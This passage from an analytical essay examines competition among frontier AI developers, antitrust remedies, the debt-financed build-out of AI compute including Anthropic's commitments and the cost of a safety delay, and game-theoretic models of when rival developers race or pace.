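His cloud figure has a similar problem, because it covers ordinary storage and web hosting as well as AI. Five companies own most of the world's AI compute, and one of them, Meta, mainly uses its chips itself. A developer looking for tens of thousands of chips in one place has fewer sellers to choose from than a business looking to host a website.

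Akimitsu has no score for applications, and a single score would mean little because a coding tool and a medical note-taker don't compete with each other. The OECD thinks the main risk comes from companies that already own popular software. Microsoft can put an assistant into Word and Google can put one above its search results, where users see it without looking for it, while a start-up with an equally good assistant has to persuade each user to seek it out.

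### The evidence of rivalry

Korinek and Vipra, who had predicted a natural monopoly, found fierce competition a year later. In September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was clearly ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 developers had surpassed the original GPT-4 in a ranking where people compare two anonymous answers and choose the better one. OpenAI's top model had only a 55.3% chance of beating Google's and a 57.7% chance of beating Anthropic's. Companies that sell such similar products tend to undercut each other until the price barely covers the cost of serving a customer. Korinek and Vipra thought the market was close to that point, but they still expected economies of scale to concentrate the market later.

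Competition has continued since then. According to the OECD, the number of developers of language models rose from 9 to 47 between January 2024 and April 2026, and quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80%. The number of developers whose models were the best at their price rose from two to eight over three years, and most models kept that position for only a few months. This count includes developers whose models are cheap for their quality, so it doesn't mean that eight companies can build the most capable systems. Lower prices per token also don't guarantee lower bills, because agents use many more tokens.

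Open-weight models limit what the leading companies can charge. Anyone with suitable chips can run one and sell access to it, so its price falls towards the cost of running it. Meta gave away its Llama models partly because it earns its money from advertising and had started too late to compete with OpenAI in selling models.

Epoch AI found that the top five developers used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, which also suggests that a challenger could still find chips. Much of the rest was already in use, though, some of it for selecting what people see on Facebook and Google. The two leaders, OpenAI and Anthropic, are also taking a growing share. Together they used 15–20% of operational compute, and OpenAI's was growing about a third faster than the world's total. Epoch AI calculates that if the pair started at 20% and kept up that pace, they would reach 40% in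 two and a half years and about 80% in five. This is an illustration, not a forecast, but it shows how quickly the spare capacity could disappear.

### The national-champion argument

Opponents of stronger competition enforcement in the United States argue that weakening large American companies would help China. They say that only very large companies can pay for frontier AI, and that China supports its own large companies. *The National Security Case for Breaking Up Big Tech* (Sitaraman, 2020) reports that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, answered calls to break up technology companies by pointing to the contest with China.

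In early 2025, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank whose funders include large technology companies, published *Why Is the FTC Working With Temu While China Advances in AI?* The paper argues that today's AI grew out of big companies' work. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and Amazon pioneered the cloud computing that lets start-ups rent computing power they could never build themselves. Microsoft, Google and Amazon then invested in OpenAI and Anthropic. On this view, the partnerships that worried the FTC are evidence of competition, since Google invested in Anthropic soon after Microsoft's $10 billion deal with OpenAI.

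James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, makes a better argument based on timing. In *Innovation and Antitrust in Competition with China*, he accepts that good research links antitrust enforcement to innovation, but argues that the benefit takes years to arrive while the disruption starts at once. When the government broke up Standard Oil, no foreign rival was waiting to take its place. Lewis fears that China could pull "irreversibly ahead" before the American industry recovered.

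Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor, thinks national security supports the opposite conclusion. He wrote that large American technology companies were working with China more than competing with it. For example, Google had announced an AI centre in Beijing, and Microsoft had made a version of Windows for the Chinese government. Both examples predate the American limits on advanced chip sales to China that began in 2022, so this part of his case is weaker now.

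Sitaraman's argument about innovation has lasted better. In the 1980s, Japan protected its electronics champions while the United States spent more than a decade fighting IBM in court. IBM grew cautious, which left room for Microsoft, Apple and others. Protected companies may also hold back inventions that threaten their main business. In the 1930s, AT&T's engineers developed recording devices that could have become answering machines, but its managers withheld them because they feared people would use the telephone less. He would combine break-ups with public research funding so that smaller companies would not have to pay for everything themselves.

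Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC until January 2025, similarly argued that "we need to choose competition over national champions," in remarks quoted in TIME. The article also gives an example from AI. Google's engineers had built a chatbot more than two years before ChatGPT, but the company's managers did not release it. One theory is that they feared it would hurt Google's search business.

DeepSeek's cheap, capable model unsettled American investors in January 2025, and both sides cited it as support. ITIF saw it as a warning that China was catching up and argued that the United States should stop attacking its best companies. The TIME article draws the opposite lesson. China's government had favoured Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba, yet a hedge fund built DeepSeek, working from openly available models. The article argues that American start-ups could do the same if large companies did not buy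 them first.

DeepSeek is poor evidence for either side. It came close to existing American models at lower cost, which is easier than overtaking them, and we can infer little from one company's success about what breaking up Google would do. OpenAI and Anthropic are more useful examples. They support Khan because neither began inside a large technology company, but they also support ITIF because both needed billions from such companies. The United States seems to have benefited from independent developers with access to rich companies' money and chips. Whether competition law would help or harm that combination depends on the particular rule.

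### What each rule would change, and what it might do to investment

**Merger control** lets an authority block or change a deal before one company gains control of another. Cloud companies have often made deals with AI developers without buying them. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares in Anthropic, according to press reports. In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI and paid $650 million for a licence, an arrangement that Korinek and Vipra call an acquisition by proxy. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that the Inflection deal counted as a merger but cleared it in September 2024. In March 2025, it found that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for a merger investigation, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control of it.

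Wider merger rules would bring more of these arrangements under review. They could also discourage investors, who often back a start-up in the hope that a large company will buy it. That risk matters most for small developers. Anthropic, by contrast, is already too large for most buyers and has filed to sell shares to the public.

Courts are also reluctant to undo old mergers. In November 2025, a federal judge rejected the FTC's attempt to make Meta give up Instagram and WhatsApp because the agency had not proved that Meta still held a monopoly.

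**Limits on exclusive deals** would let a developer buy computing from whichever cloud company offered the best terms. A cloud company investing in the developer might then pay less for its stake, since the developer's guaranteed business is part of what it is buying. OpenAI's experience suggests that the loss would be small. Microsoft used to be its exclusive cloud provider, but OpenAI signed with Google in 2025 and Amazon in February 2026, according to Epoch AI, and its compute budget still roughly tripled that year. Investors were unusually eager at the time, so such limits might cost a developer more in a downturn.

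An American court has already applied such a limit to an AI product. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, and in September 2025 he barred it from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine, its Chrome browser or its Gemini assistant. Google may still pay to have its products placed on phones. Mehta refused to make Google sell Chrome, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search.

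**Separating cloud from models** would go further. A company that rents out computing could not also build frontier models, and a strict version would stop it from owning shares in a developer. The cloud company would then have no model of its own to favour when chips were short. But Google DeepMind would lose the parent company that supplies its chips and money, and under the strict version Anthropic would lose two large shareholders. Amazon and Google might also put less effort into chips that compete with Nvidia's.

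The national-champion argument is strongest here. According to a forecast cited by the OECD, the five largest American technology companies expected to spend about $660 billion on capital investment in 2026. If separation made them build less, the public research money that Sitaraman proposes would have to replace some of that spending. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 gave the whole American chip industry only a little over $50 billion. In the Google case, the Justice Department retreated from a step much smaller than separation. It asked the court to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, then dropped the request in March 2025 after Anthropic warned that a sale would hurt Anthropic itself.

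**Equal-access duties** would regulate how companies treat their customers without changing who owns the companies. A cloud company would have to offer chips to rival developers on the same terms it gives its partners. A developer could have a similar duty towards companies that build applications on its models. Vipra and Korinek compare this to public utility regulation, which requires reasonable prices, quality standards and a right of access.

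A regulator would find it hard to decide what counts as the same terms. A customer who rents 100,000 chips for five years would normally pay less per chip than one who wants 500 for a week, and the regulator would have to judge how large a discount is fair. If it set prices too low, cloud companies would have less reason to build data centres, and the shortage would last longer. A duty not to discriminate without justification would carry less risk.

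Access rules are easier to apply to finished products. In December 2025, Italy's competition authority, which was still investigating Meta, ordered the company to suspend terms that kept rival AI chatbots off WhatsApp. Opening WhatsApp to rivals does not take chips away from Meta, so it should have little effect on the company's investment.

For frontier models, equal access can conflict with safety. A developer may first give a few security companies a model that is good at finding software flaws, so that they can repair the flaws before attackers learn of them. The OECD warns that such selective access can also favour large incumbents. A rule requiring equal access would need a safety exception, and someone outside the company would have to check that the danger was real.

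None of these measures can do much about the most concentrated layers. A court order can't give a second company the ability to make the machines that only ASML makes. Akimitsu argues that antitrust can't reach these layers because they are in foreign or state hands. That is a little too strong, since American law can apply to foreign companies whose conduct harms American customers, and Nvidia is American.

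More competition would not necessarily make developers more careful. Vipra and Korinek warn that rivals may release models sooner and spend less on safety research, while a company with a secure position can wait. They also warn that a dominant company has more power to shape the rules that govern it. Competition authorities are not set up to settle that trade-off, and the laws they enforce can hinder an agreement between developers to slow down together. The FTC's study showed that a public body can compel these companies to hand over their contracts and internal documents, but the FTC asked about market power, not whether the models were safe to release.

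## How the money is raised and what a delay costs

Frontier developers have so far found enough money to keep building, but most of it commits them to years of fixed payments. If the next model is delayed, they still owe those payments while its income arrives later, so to that extent they depend on fast returns. Still, a delay of two or three months would use up only a small part of the money Anthropic has available, and in autumn 2026 investors worried most about how much the industry was spending.

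### How hyperscalers outgrew their own cash

Hyperscalers used to pay for data centres out of operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before investing. Epoch AI fitted growth trends to the accounts of Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Microsoft and Oracle from early 2023 to early 2026. Capital expenditure, which is spending on lasting assets such as chips and buildings, was growing by about 70% a year, and operating cash flow by about 23%. At those rates, a company that spends 72% of its operating cash flow on capital expenditure one year will spend all of it the next. The two trends cross around the third quarter of 2026, when free cash flow, the operating cash flow left after capital expenditure, would fall to zero.

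This was a simple extrapolation, and a different starting date moved the crossing by about three months. The accounts for that quarter roughly matched the extrapolation. The table combines cash flow figures from *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (Wang 王, 2026), a Chinese report on the companies' results, with spending plans from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

| Company | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 | Planned capital expenditure, 2026 |
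|---|---|---|
| Amazon | −$33.5 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | −$9.1 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | −$2.1 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | +$18.6 billion | $170 billion |

Free cash flow at Alphabet and Meta turned negative sooner than their trends implied, though Alphabet's figure includes a $5.2 billion European fine. All four companies remain profitable because they spread the cost of chips over several years when calculating profit.

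Spending forecasts have kept rising. Analysts' consensus for 2026 went from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026). Fitzgerald expects the four companies to spend about a trillion dollars in 2027, and Wang reports that the industry expects $1.3 trillion. Wang also cites the credit-rating agency S&P, which expects six large builders, including Oracle and SpaceX, to have negative cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029.

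The five hyperscalers now rely more on outside investors to fund their capital expenditure. FactSet (2026), a financial data company, found that new debt rose from 9% of that expenditure in the 2024 financial year to 32% in the year to mid-2026. In June, Alphabet announced a share sale of $84.75 billion, the largest ever by a listed company, although $40 billion of it was mainly to cover taxes on employees' share awards.

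Hyperscalers also rent data centres that other companies borrow to build. Meta, for example, is funding a fifth of the $41 billion cost of sites in Louisiana and Texas and will lease them once they are ready. FactSet counted about $820 billion of lease-related commitments that don't yet appear as debts on the five companies' balance sheets. Oracle, which has borrowed heavily to build data centres for OpenAI, now has a credit rating one step above speculative grade.

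### From a loan to a working data centre

In November 2025, Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for American computing infrastructure. Its revenue was then running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan.

About $34.5 billion of the money pays for chips. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo, along with Blackstone and several banks, lend this sum to a company that exists only for this deal. The company buys racks of TPUs, Google's AI chips, and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and repay the loans. The lenders release their money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so the sum at risk roughly matches the value of the equipment they could seize. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the chips, can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. Broadcom then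 covers remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported limit of $29 billion.

The other $15.2 billion pays for buildings at five sites. At one of them, Lake Mariner, the developer TeraWulf is borrowing $3.2 billion at 7.75% to construct data centres. The cloud company Fluidstack will rent them for ten years and supply the capacity to Anthropic. Google has promised to cover some of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying, and in return received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares.

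These guarantees make borrowing cheaper. Most of the chip debt that Broadcom backs carries 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion it doesn't back carries 8.5%. The guarantee explains only part of the difference, since the lenders who have it are also first in line to be repaid.

Epoch AI concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. Lenders had committed much of this money before Anthropic's revenue took off, and some accepted the risk without a guarantee. A later deal, made in October 2026, supports this conclusion. Three banks and Blackstone agreed to fund another company that will buy Broadcom chips and lease them to Anthropic, Dina reports. Broadcom again agreed to absorb losses, this time on a $63 billion deal, even though Anthropic's growth had already slowed.

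But the guarantors are also Anthropic's suppliers. If demand for AI fell sharply, Broadcom would lose chip sales just as lenders called on its guarantees. Anthropic is an unusually attractive borrower. By contrast, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) attributes weaker demand for OpenAI shares to the company's heavy spending on compute. OpenAI had an operating loss of $12.3 billion on revenue of $6.7 billion in the second quarter, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*.

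### What Anthropic has promised to pay

On November 2, 2026, Anthropic updated the filing that American law requires before a company sells shares to the public. Third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion. The company blamed its $567 million operating loss mainly on expensive short-term compute and on $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Nolan notes that without the donation charges and share-based pay, the company made a profit of 15% of revenue, down from 19% in the previous quarter. Spending on compute was 58% of revenue, up from 48%.

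Rijo describes Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments as spending over the next two decades, with about $121 billion going to Google's cloud business. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that $70 billion falls due within 12 months, which is the more useful number for judging the pressure on Anthropic. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would take in about $68 billion in a year, less than it owes in these payments even before salaries. It must either grow further or draw on its cash, investments and credit line, which came to $146.6 billion at the end of September.

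Revenue growth may be slower than the quarterly totals suggest. In the commentary *Anthropic's growth just flattened (really)*, Blodget (2026) estimates monthly figures from press reports and argues that Anthropic's revenue barely rose between July and September. A few months of estimates can't show whether this will last.

### The price of 60 to 90 days

Anthropic pays for its rented chips whether or not it uses them, and its third-quarter compute bill of $9.9 billion comes to about $108 million a day. Amodei has proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. A simple formula gives the cost of the compute that such a wait could waste:

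compute cost of a wait = daily compute bill × days × share of capacity left idle

Less than a third of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers, so the table counts two-thirds of the company's capacity as research.

| What stands idle | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| All capacity | $6.5 billion | $9.7 billion |
| All research capacity | $4.3 billion | $6.5 billion |
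| Half of research capacity | $2.2 billion | $3.2 billion |

The first row is an upper bound on the compute cost at the third quarter's rate of spending. Anthropic could keep selling its existing models during the delay, and it could use research chips to serve more customers or to test the new model for dangers. Axios reported in April that the industry could not buy enough compute to meet demand even at record spending, so customers would probably use many of those chips. With some warning, Anthropic could also let some of its short-term contracts lapse.

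Other contracts take longer to end. If Anthropic gave SpaceX the required 90 days' notice on the first day of a 90-day wait, it would still pay about $3.75 billion and lose the chips just as the wait ended.

The upper bound will also rise as new capacity arrives. If the $70 billion due over the next 12 months is spread evenly, the amount due over 60 to 90 days will be $11.5 billion to $17.3 billion.

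The calculation leaves out the revenue a new model would have earned. Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters. If a new model would bring another increase of that size, a one-quarter delay would lose the company up to $5.4 billion of revenue, less the cost of serving those customers. It would lose more if customers moved to a rival that did not have to wait. Older models also lose value over time. According to Nolan, price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth in the third quarter.

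A delay could also make new loans more expensive. If lenders demanded 8.5% instead of 5.75% on $24 billion, annual interest would rise by $660 million. This calculation does not include the harm avoided if the delay prevents an accident.

Anthropic could afford the compute cost, since the highest figure in the table, $9.7 billion, is less than 7% of the cash, investments and credit it had available in September. OpenAI would find it harder. Based on its 2026 compute budget of about $50 billion, a 90-day wait would cost it up to $12.3 billion, as much as its entire operating loss in the second quarter. A rule that treats all developers alike can therefore put much more strain on those already losing money.

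Investors in Anthropic already accept some risk of delay. According to Rijo, the company warns in the filing that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its own safety policy for AI that dramatically speeds up progress. Meeting this threshold would trigger extra safety rules.

### Why governments come to depend on the spending

Governments also have reason to fear a slowdown, because capital expenditure counts as investment in a country's economic output. The $720 billion to $740 billion that the four companies plan to spend in 2026 is a little over 2% of an American economy of roughly $30 trillion. That share overstates the contribution to output, since some of the money goes abroad and statisticians subtract imported chips. Economic growth depends on the change in spending from one year to the next. If the companies spent the same amount in 2027, AI investment would add nothing to growth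 that year, so a government that wants the boost to continue needs the spending to keep rising.

Jobs follow a similar pattern. A data centre employs many builders and electricians during construction and far fewer people once it is running, so the construction jobs last only as long as companies keep starting new projects.

Falling share prices can hurt a government too, because they reduce household wealth and tax receipts. In October 2026, fears about AI spending helped to wipe $1 trillion from the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). A new safety law did not cause this fall. Meta's shares dropped 7% after it raised the lower end of its spending plans, and Phillips (2026), in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*, read the drop as a sign that investors were growing wary of the cost. Alphabet's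 shares fell more than 12% in a day, though disappointing advertising revenue also contributed. Investors can therefore push companies to spend less as well as to move faster.

Defence ministries depend on the developers in a different way. In July 2025, the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. That is little money for companies of this size, but a military that builds a model into its work can't easily replace it. The military therefore has reason to keep the supplier in business and to check that the model is reliable.

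### The dispute over a federal backstop

A government's stake would grow if it guaranteed the developers' debts. On November 5, 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested a government guarantee for AI financing and later modified her comments, according to a news item alongside The Information's *Anthropic Blindsides Its Business Partners*. Under such a guarantee, taxpayers would repay lenders if OpenAI could not, so lenders would charge less interest.

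Friar soon wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout and argued that if one frontier company failed, others would take its place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then said the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, though it had discussed loan guarantees for chip factories in the United States, which he treated as a separate matter.

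A guarantee has a reasonable economic case because, if the country needs the infrastructure anyway, cheaper borrowing gets more of it built for the same money. But taxpayers would bear part of any loss, which would give the government a financial reason to avoid rules that might reduce OpenAI's income. Taxpayers would not receive any of the profits unless the government also took shares in the company.

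Sacks's answer works if one developer fails through its own mistakes, but less well if demand for AI falls everywhere. Every developer and many of their lenders would then be in trouble at once, and a government might feel forced to step in despite having promised not to.

Since then, suppliers have provided much of the kind of support Friar described. Broadcom's guarantees for Anthropic's chips lower the cost of borrowing without a federal guarantee, but they give the public no say in how Anthropic behaves.

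### Whether slower building would protect investors

Rules that slow the industry might even help the people who finance it. Each company builds partly because its competitors do, and if they all build for the same customers, there will be too much capacity. Blodget writes that CoreWeave and similar cloud companies borrowed tens of billions of dollars on the assumption that demand would keep growing extremely fast. A shared limit on the pace of development could reduce their risk, since no company would fall behind its competitors by ordering fewer chips.

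The risk is larger because chips wear out or become obsolete much sooner than buildings do. FactSet estimates that computing equipment will make up about 60% of the hyperscalers' data-centre investment in 2026, up from 43% in 2022. The companies assume this equipment will last five or six years. If it lasts only three or four, their profits will be much lower than their accounts now suggest. Old chips still rent and resell well, partly because of today's shortage, which overbuilding would end.

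Microsoft's latest results give a small hint of what slower building might look like. The company spent less than planned in the third quarter because other companies delivered data centres late. Its cloud business, Azure, still grew by 48%, and investors welcomed the results, according to Wang. But one quarter of unplanned underspending is weak evidence, and Microsoft might have grown faster with the missing capacity.

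Disclosure rules have a clearer benefit for investors. Securities law made Anthropic publish its commitments and short-term costs, so anyone thinking of buying its shares can now judge whether the company has ordered too much.

A rule that delays new models could make overbuilding worse, because it would not cancel the data centres that companies have already ordered and might reduce the revenue they need to pay for them. The effect depends largely on how early the rule is announced. Anthropic orders capacity up to 18 months ahead. With that much notice of a 90-day wait, it could order fewer chips for the period, and the main effect would be delayed revenue. If the wait began next week, Anthropic would also have to pay for the chips it had already ordered.

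## Models of why rivals in a race take more risk

Anthropic has enough money to wait 90 days before using a much stronger model, but it may be less willing to wait if OpenAI and Google carry on. The argument's fourth claim is that rivalry puts cautious developers at a disadvantage. Game theorists, who study decisions whose results depend on what others decide, have built models of when this should happen. In these models, rivalry generally leads developers to take more risk, but it doesn't always force them to race. If a disaster would harm the rivals themselves enough, and each can quickly see what the other is doing, restraint can be in the interest of both. These results depend on assumptions, and nobody has measured most of the quantities involved for real AI companies.

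### Cutting corners to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

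A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability lies between 0 and a maximum, μ, which determines how much cutting corners can achieve. Precautions lower a team's score by at most one point, so they rarely change the winner when μ is 10 but often do when μ is 1.

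Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, because the AI works with probability s and the team prefers its own success to a rival's by e. The price is an extra chance ε of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team wins. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the price:

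(s × e) ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, so s = μ ÷ (e × n)

If the calculated safety level is above 1, the teams choose complete safety. Their choices form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Doubling either the number of teams or the enmity between them halves the safety level. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so its own precautions are less likely to matter.

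Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. The table applies their formulas with μ set to 2.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Risk if no team knows any capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

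Information raises the risk because teams can use it to see when a gamble is worthwhile. A team that knows it is weak gambles because it has little chance otherwise. When every team's capability is public, the danger comes from close races. The leading team sets its safety level at its lead in capability divided by the enmity between teams, so with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, its safety level is 0.2 and it accepts an 80% chance of disaster.

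In some cases, though, the race is safer when all capabilities are public. With two teams, enmity of 0.5 and μ of 1, the risk is then 42%, compared with 56% when each team knows only its own capability. More teams can also make the race slightly safer. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and a larger field is less likely to have a weak winner. With enmity of 0.5 and μ of 4, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

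*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) supports the usual result that risk rises with the number of rivals. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and spreading the same total resources over more firms shifts spending towards speed. In a large enough market, firms race even though they expect to lose, on average, from reaching artificial general intelligence. Mergers can therefore improve outcomes in some circumstances, which complicates the case for the competition policies described earlier.

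In the 2013 model, the highest score always wins, but real research involves luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adapts the model to two countries and lets the weaker side win sometimes. When small leads are less decisive, both countries take fewer risks, because cutting corners adds less to their chance of winning. Luck can also reverse the effect of information. In the paper's main example, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only if a lead of 0.1 points gives a country at least a 65% chance of winning.

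Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with cases from the Cold War. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 while the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information might have prevented some of that buildup. But the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 was a public and truthful demonstration, and it started the space race. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the model, so they are not a test of it.

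### When going slower pays both firms more

In these two models, each side chooses its safety level once and can't respond to what the other does. Real developers can speed up, slow down and watch each other. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) models two firms that can do the same.

At every moment, each firm chooses a development speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and public institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once it is above, a disaster can happen at any time, and the rate of disaster, called the hazard, stays the same or rises as the firm gets further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Pausing doesn't remove the danger at once, because existing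 capability stays dangerous until the threshold catches up.

Before any disaster, a firm's profit depends on both firms' capabilities:

profit = exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, α is the proportional rate at which a firm's own capability raises its profit, and β is the rate at which its rival's capability lowers that profit. They assume that α is larger than β, so profits grow when both firms advance together.

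Suppose the firms start level with each other and with the safety threshold. If both pace, they advance at speed g and stay on the threshold. Their profits grow at the rate g(α − β), with no risk of disaster. If r is the rate at which firms discount future profits, the value of pacing forever, as a multiple of current annual profit, is:

value of joint pacing = 1 ÷ [r − g(α − β)]

If both race, their profits grow faster, at the rate α − β, but they may lose everything. The hazard can rise during the race, so the paper replaces it with the effective hazard, λ, which is the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same amount:

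value of joint racing = 1 ÷ [r − (α − β) + λ]

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when the bottom of its fraction is no larger:

r − g(α − β) ≤ r − (α − β) + λ

Subtracting r from both sides and rearranging gives the pacing condition:

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the extra profit growth that both firms get from racing, and the left-hand side is the danger they accept for it.

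One of the paper's examples uses α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = ½ and λ = 0.9. If we take the unit of time to be ten years, the yearly rates are α = 0.20, β = 0.10, r = 0.30 and λ = 0.09, while g is still ½ because it compares two speeds. Racing makes profits grow by 10% a year instead of 5%, and creates a hazard of 9% a year. The condition holds, since 0.09 is more than ½ × 0.10 = 0.05. Pacing is worth 4.00 years of current profit (1 ÷ 0.25), and racing is worth 3.45 (1 ÷ 0.29). None of these figures is an estimate for the AI industry.

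### Only racing, both possible, or only pacing

The pacing condition compares two futures in which the firms behave alike. It doesn't establish that either firm would choose to pace, since each controls only its own speed. Fudenberg and Koh therefore looked for equilibria in which each firm's speed is its best response to the other's at every possible position of the two firms and the safety threshold, and they found two cutoffs.

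The lower cutoff, (1 − g)(α − β), is the same as in the pacing condition but comes from a different argument. A firm level with its rival can always race, and the rival can't go faster than racing, so racing guarantees the firm at least the value of joint racing. If that exceeds the value of pacing, neither firm will keep pacing. Above the cutoff, pacing can last.

The upper cutoff is (1 − g)α. Suppose a firm is slightly ahead of a rival that will race whatever happens. The rival's progress hurts the leader's profits either way, so β doesn't affect the leader's decision. By slowing to the safe speed, the leader gives up (1 − g)α of growth and avoids the hazard until the rival catches up. If the effective hazard is above this cutoff, the leader does better by slowing down even without cooperation, so it is no longer an equilibrium for both firms to race from every position.

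In the example, the cutoffs are 5% and 10% a year.

| Effective hazard per year | Value of joint racing (years of current profit) | Value of joint pacing | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4.35 | 4.00 | Only racing |
| 9% | 3.45 | 4.00 | Racing and pacing both possible |
| 15% | 2.86 | 4.00 | Only pacing |

At 9%, both firms would prefer to pace, but they can end up racing because of what each expects the other to do. Suppose a firm on the safety threshold has a lead worth one year of full-speed work. It slows to the safe speed, and its rival takes two years to catch up. If the rival then paces too, slowing down is worth 3.70 years of current profit to the leader. If the rival keeps racing and the leader has to resume racing, slowing down is worth 3.40 years. Racing from the start is worth 3.45, so the leader's best choice depends on what it expects the rival to do after catching up.

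Under "only pacing", the firms still race from some starting points. If capability is already far above the safety threshold, a pause has to be long, and the firms stay exposed throughout. With a constant hazard of 9% a year, the formulas imply that two level firms would pause for up to about 15 months to let safety catch up, but would keep racing if it needed longer.

The first row of the table matters most for public policy. A hazard of 3% a year is too small to stop the firms from racing, but it implies a 45% chance of disaster within twenty years. The firms in the model care only about their own lost profits, so two rivals can have good commercial reasons to take a risk that the public would reject. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted harm to other people.

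Faster safety research reduces danger directly and also makes pacing more attractive. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall from 5% and 10% to 2% and 4%, because a firm gives up less growth by keeping to the safe speed. Pacing would then be possible at a hazard of 3%. Impatience makes pacing less attractive if the hazard grows during a race, because an impatient firm gives less weight to the later, more dangerous years. A company whose investors want fast returns is therefore less likely to pace.

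Fudenberg and Koh's earlier model, in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), has firms choose when to stop developing a technology for good. They show that two rivals who can see each other always take the technology at least as far as a monopolist would. In one of their examples, development ends when the hazard reaches 0.30 per unit of time if each firm keeps half the market whatever it does. If a better model also wins customers from the rival, development ends at a hazard between 0.43 and 0.80.

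### What each rival can see

A firm can respond to its rival only if it knows what the rival is doing. AI companies use new models internally before they release them, so outsiders may see progress late. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* includes a version of its model where capability becomes visible, earns money and creates danger only after a fixed lag. Each firm paces as long as its rival appears to be pacing, and races forever once it sees its rival race. During the lag, a firm can race in secret and build a lead that its rival can't erase by racing later.

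The damage depends on how much the firms have to lose. With the same illustrative figures and a constant hazard of 6% a year, pacing is only slightly better than racing, and it breaks down if the lag is longer than about ten and a half months, which is long enough for a cheat to gain a lead worth about five months of full-speed work. With a hazard of 9%, pacing holds for lags of up to six years. Pacing fails at any lag if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, and it can hold however long the lag is once the hazard exceeds the upper one.

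Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access to a company, could shorten the lag. A company might welcome one, because its rival will pace only if the rival can see that the company is pacing too.

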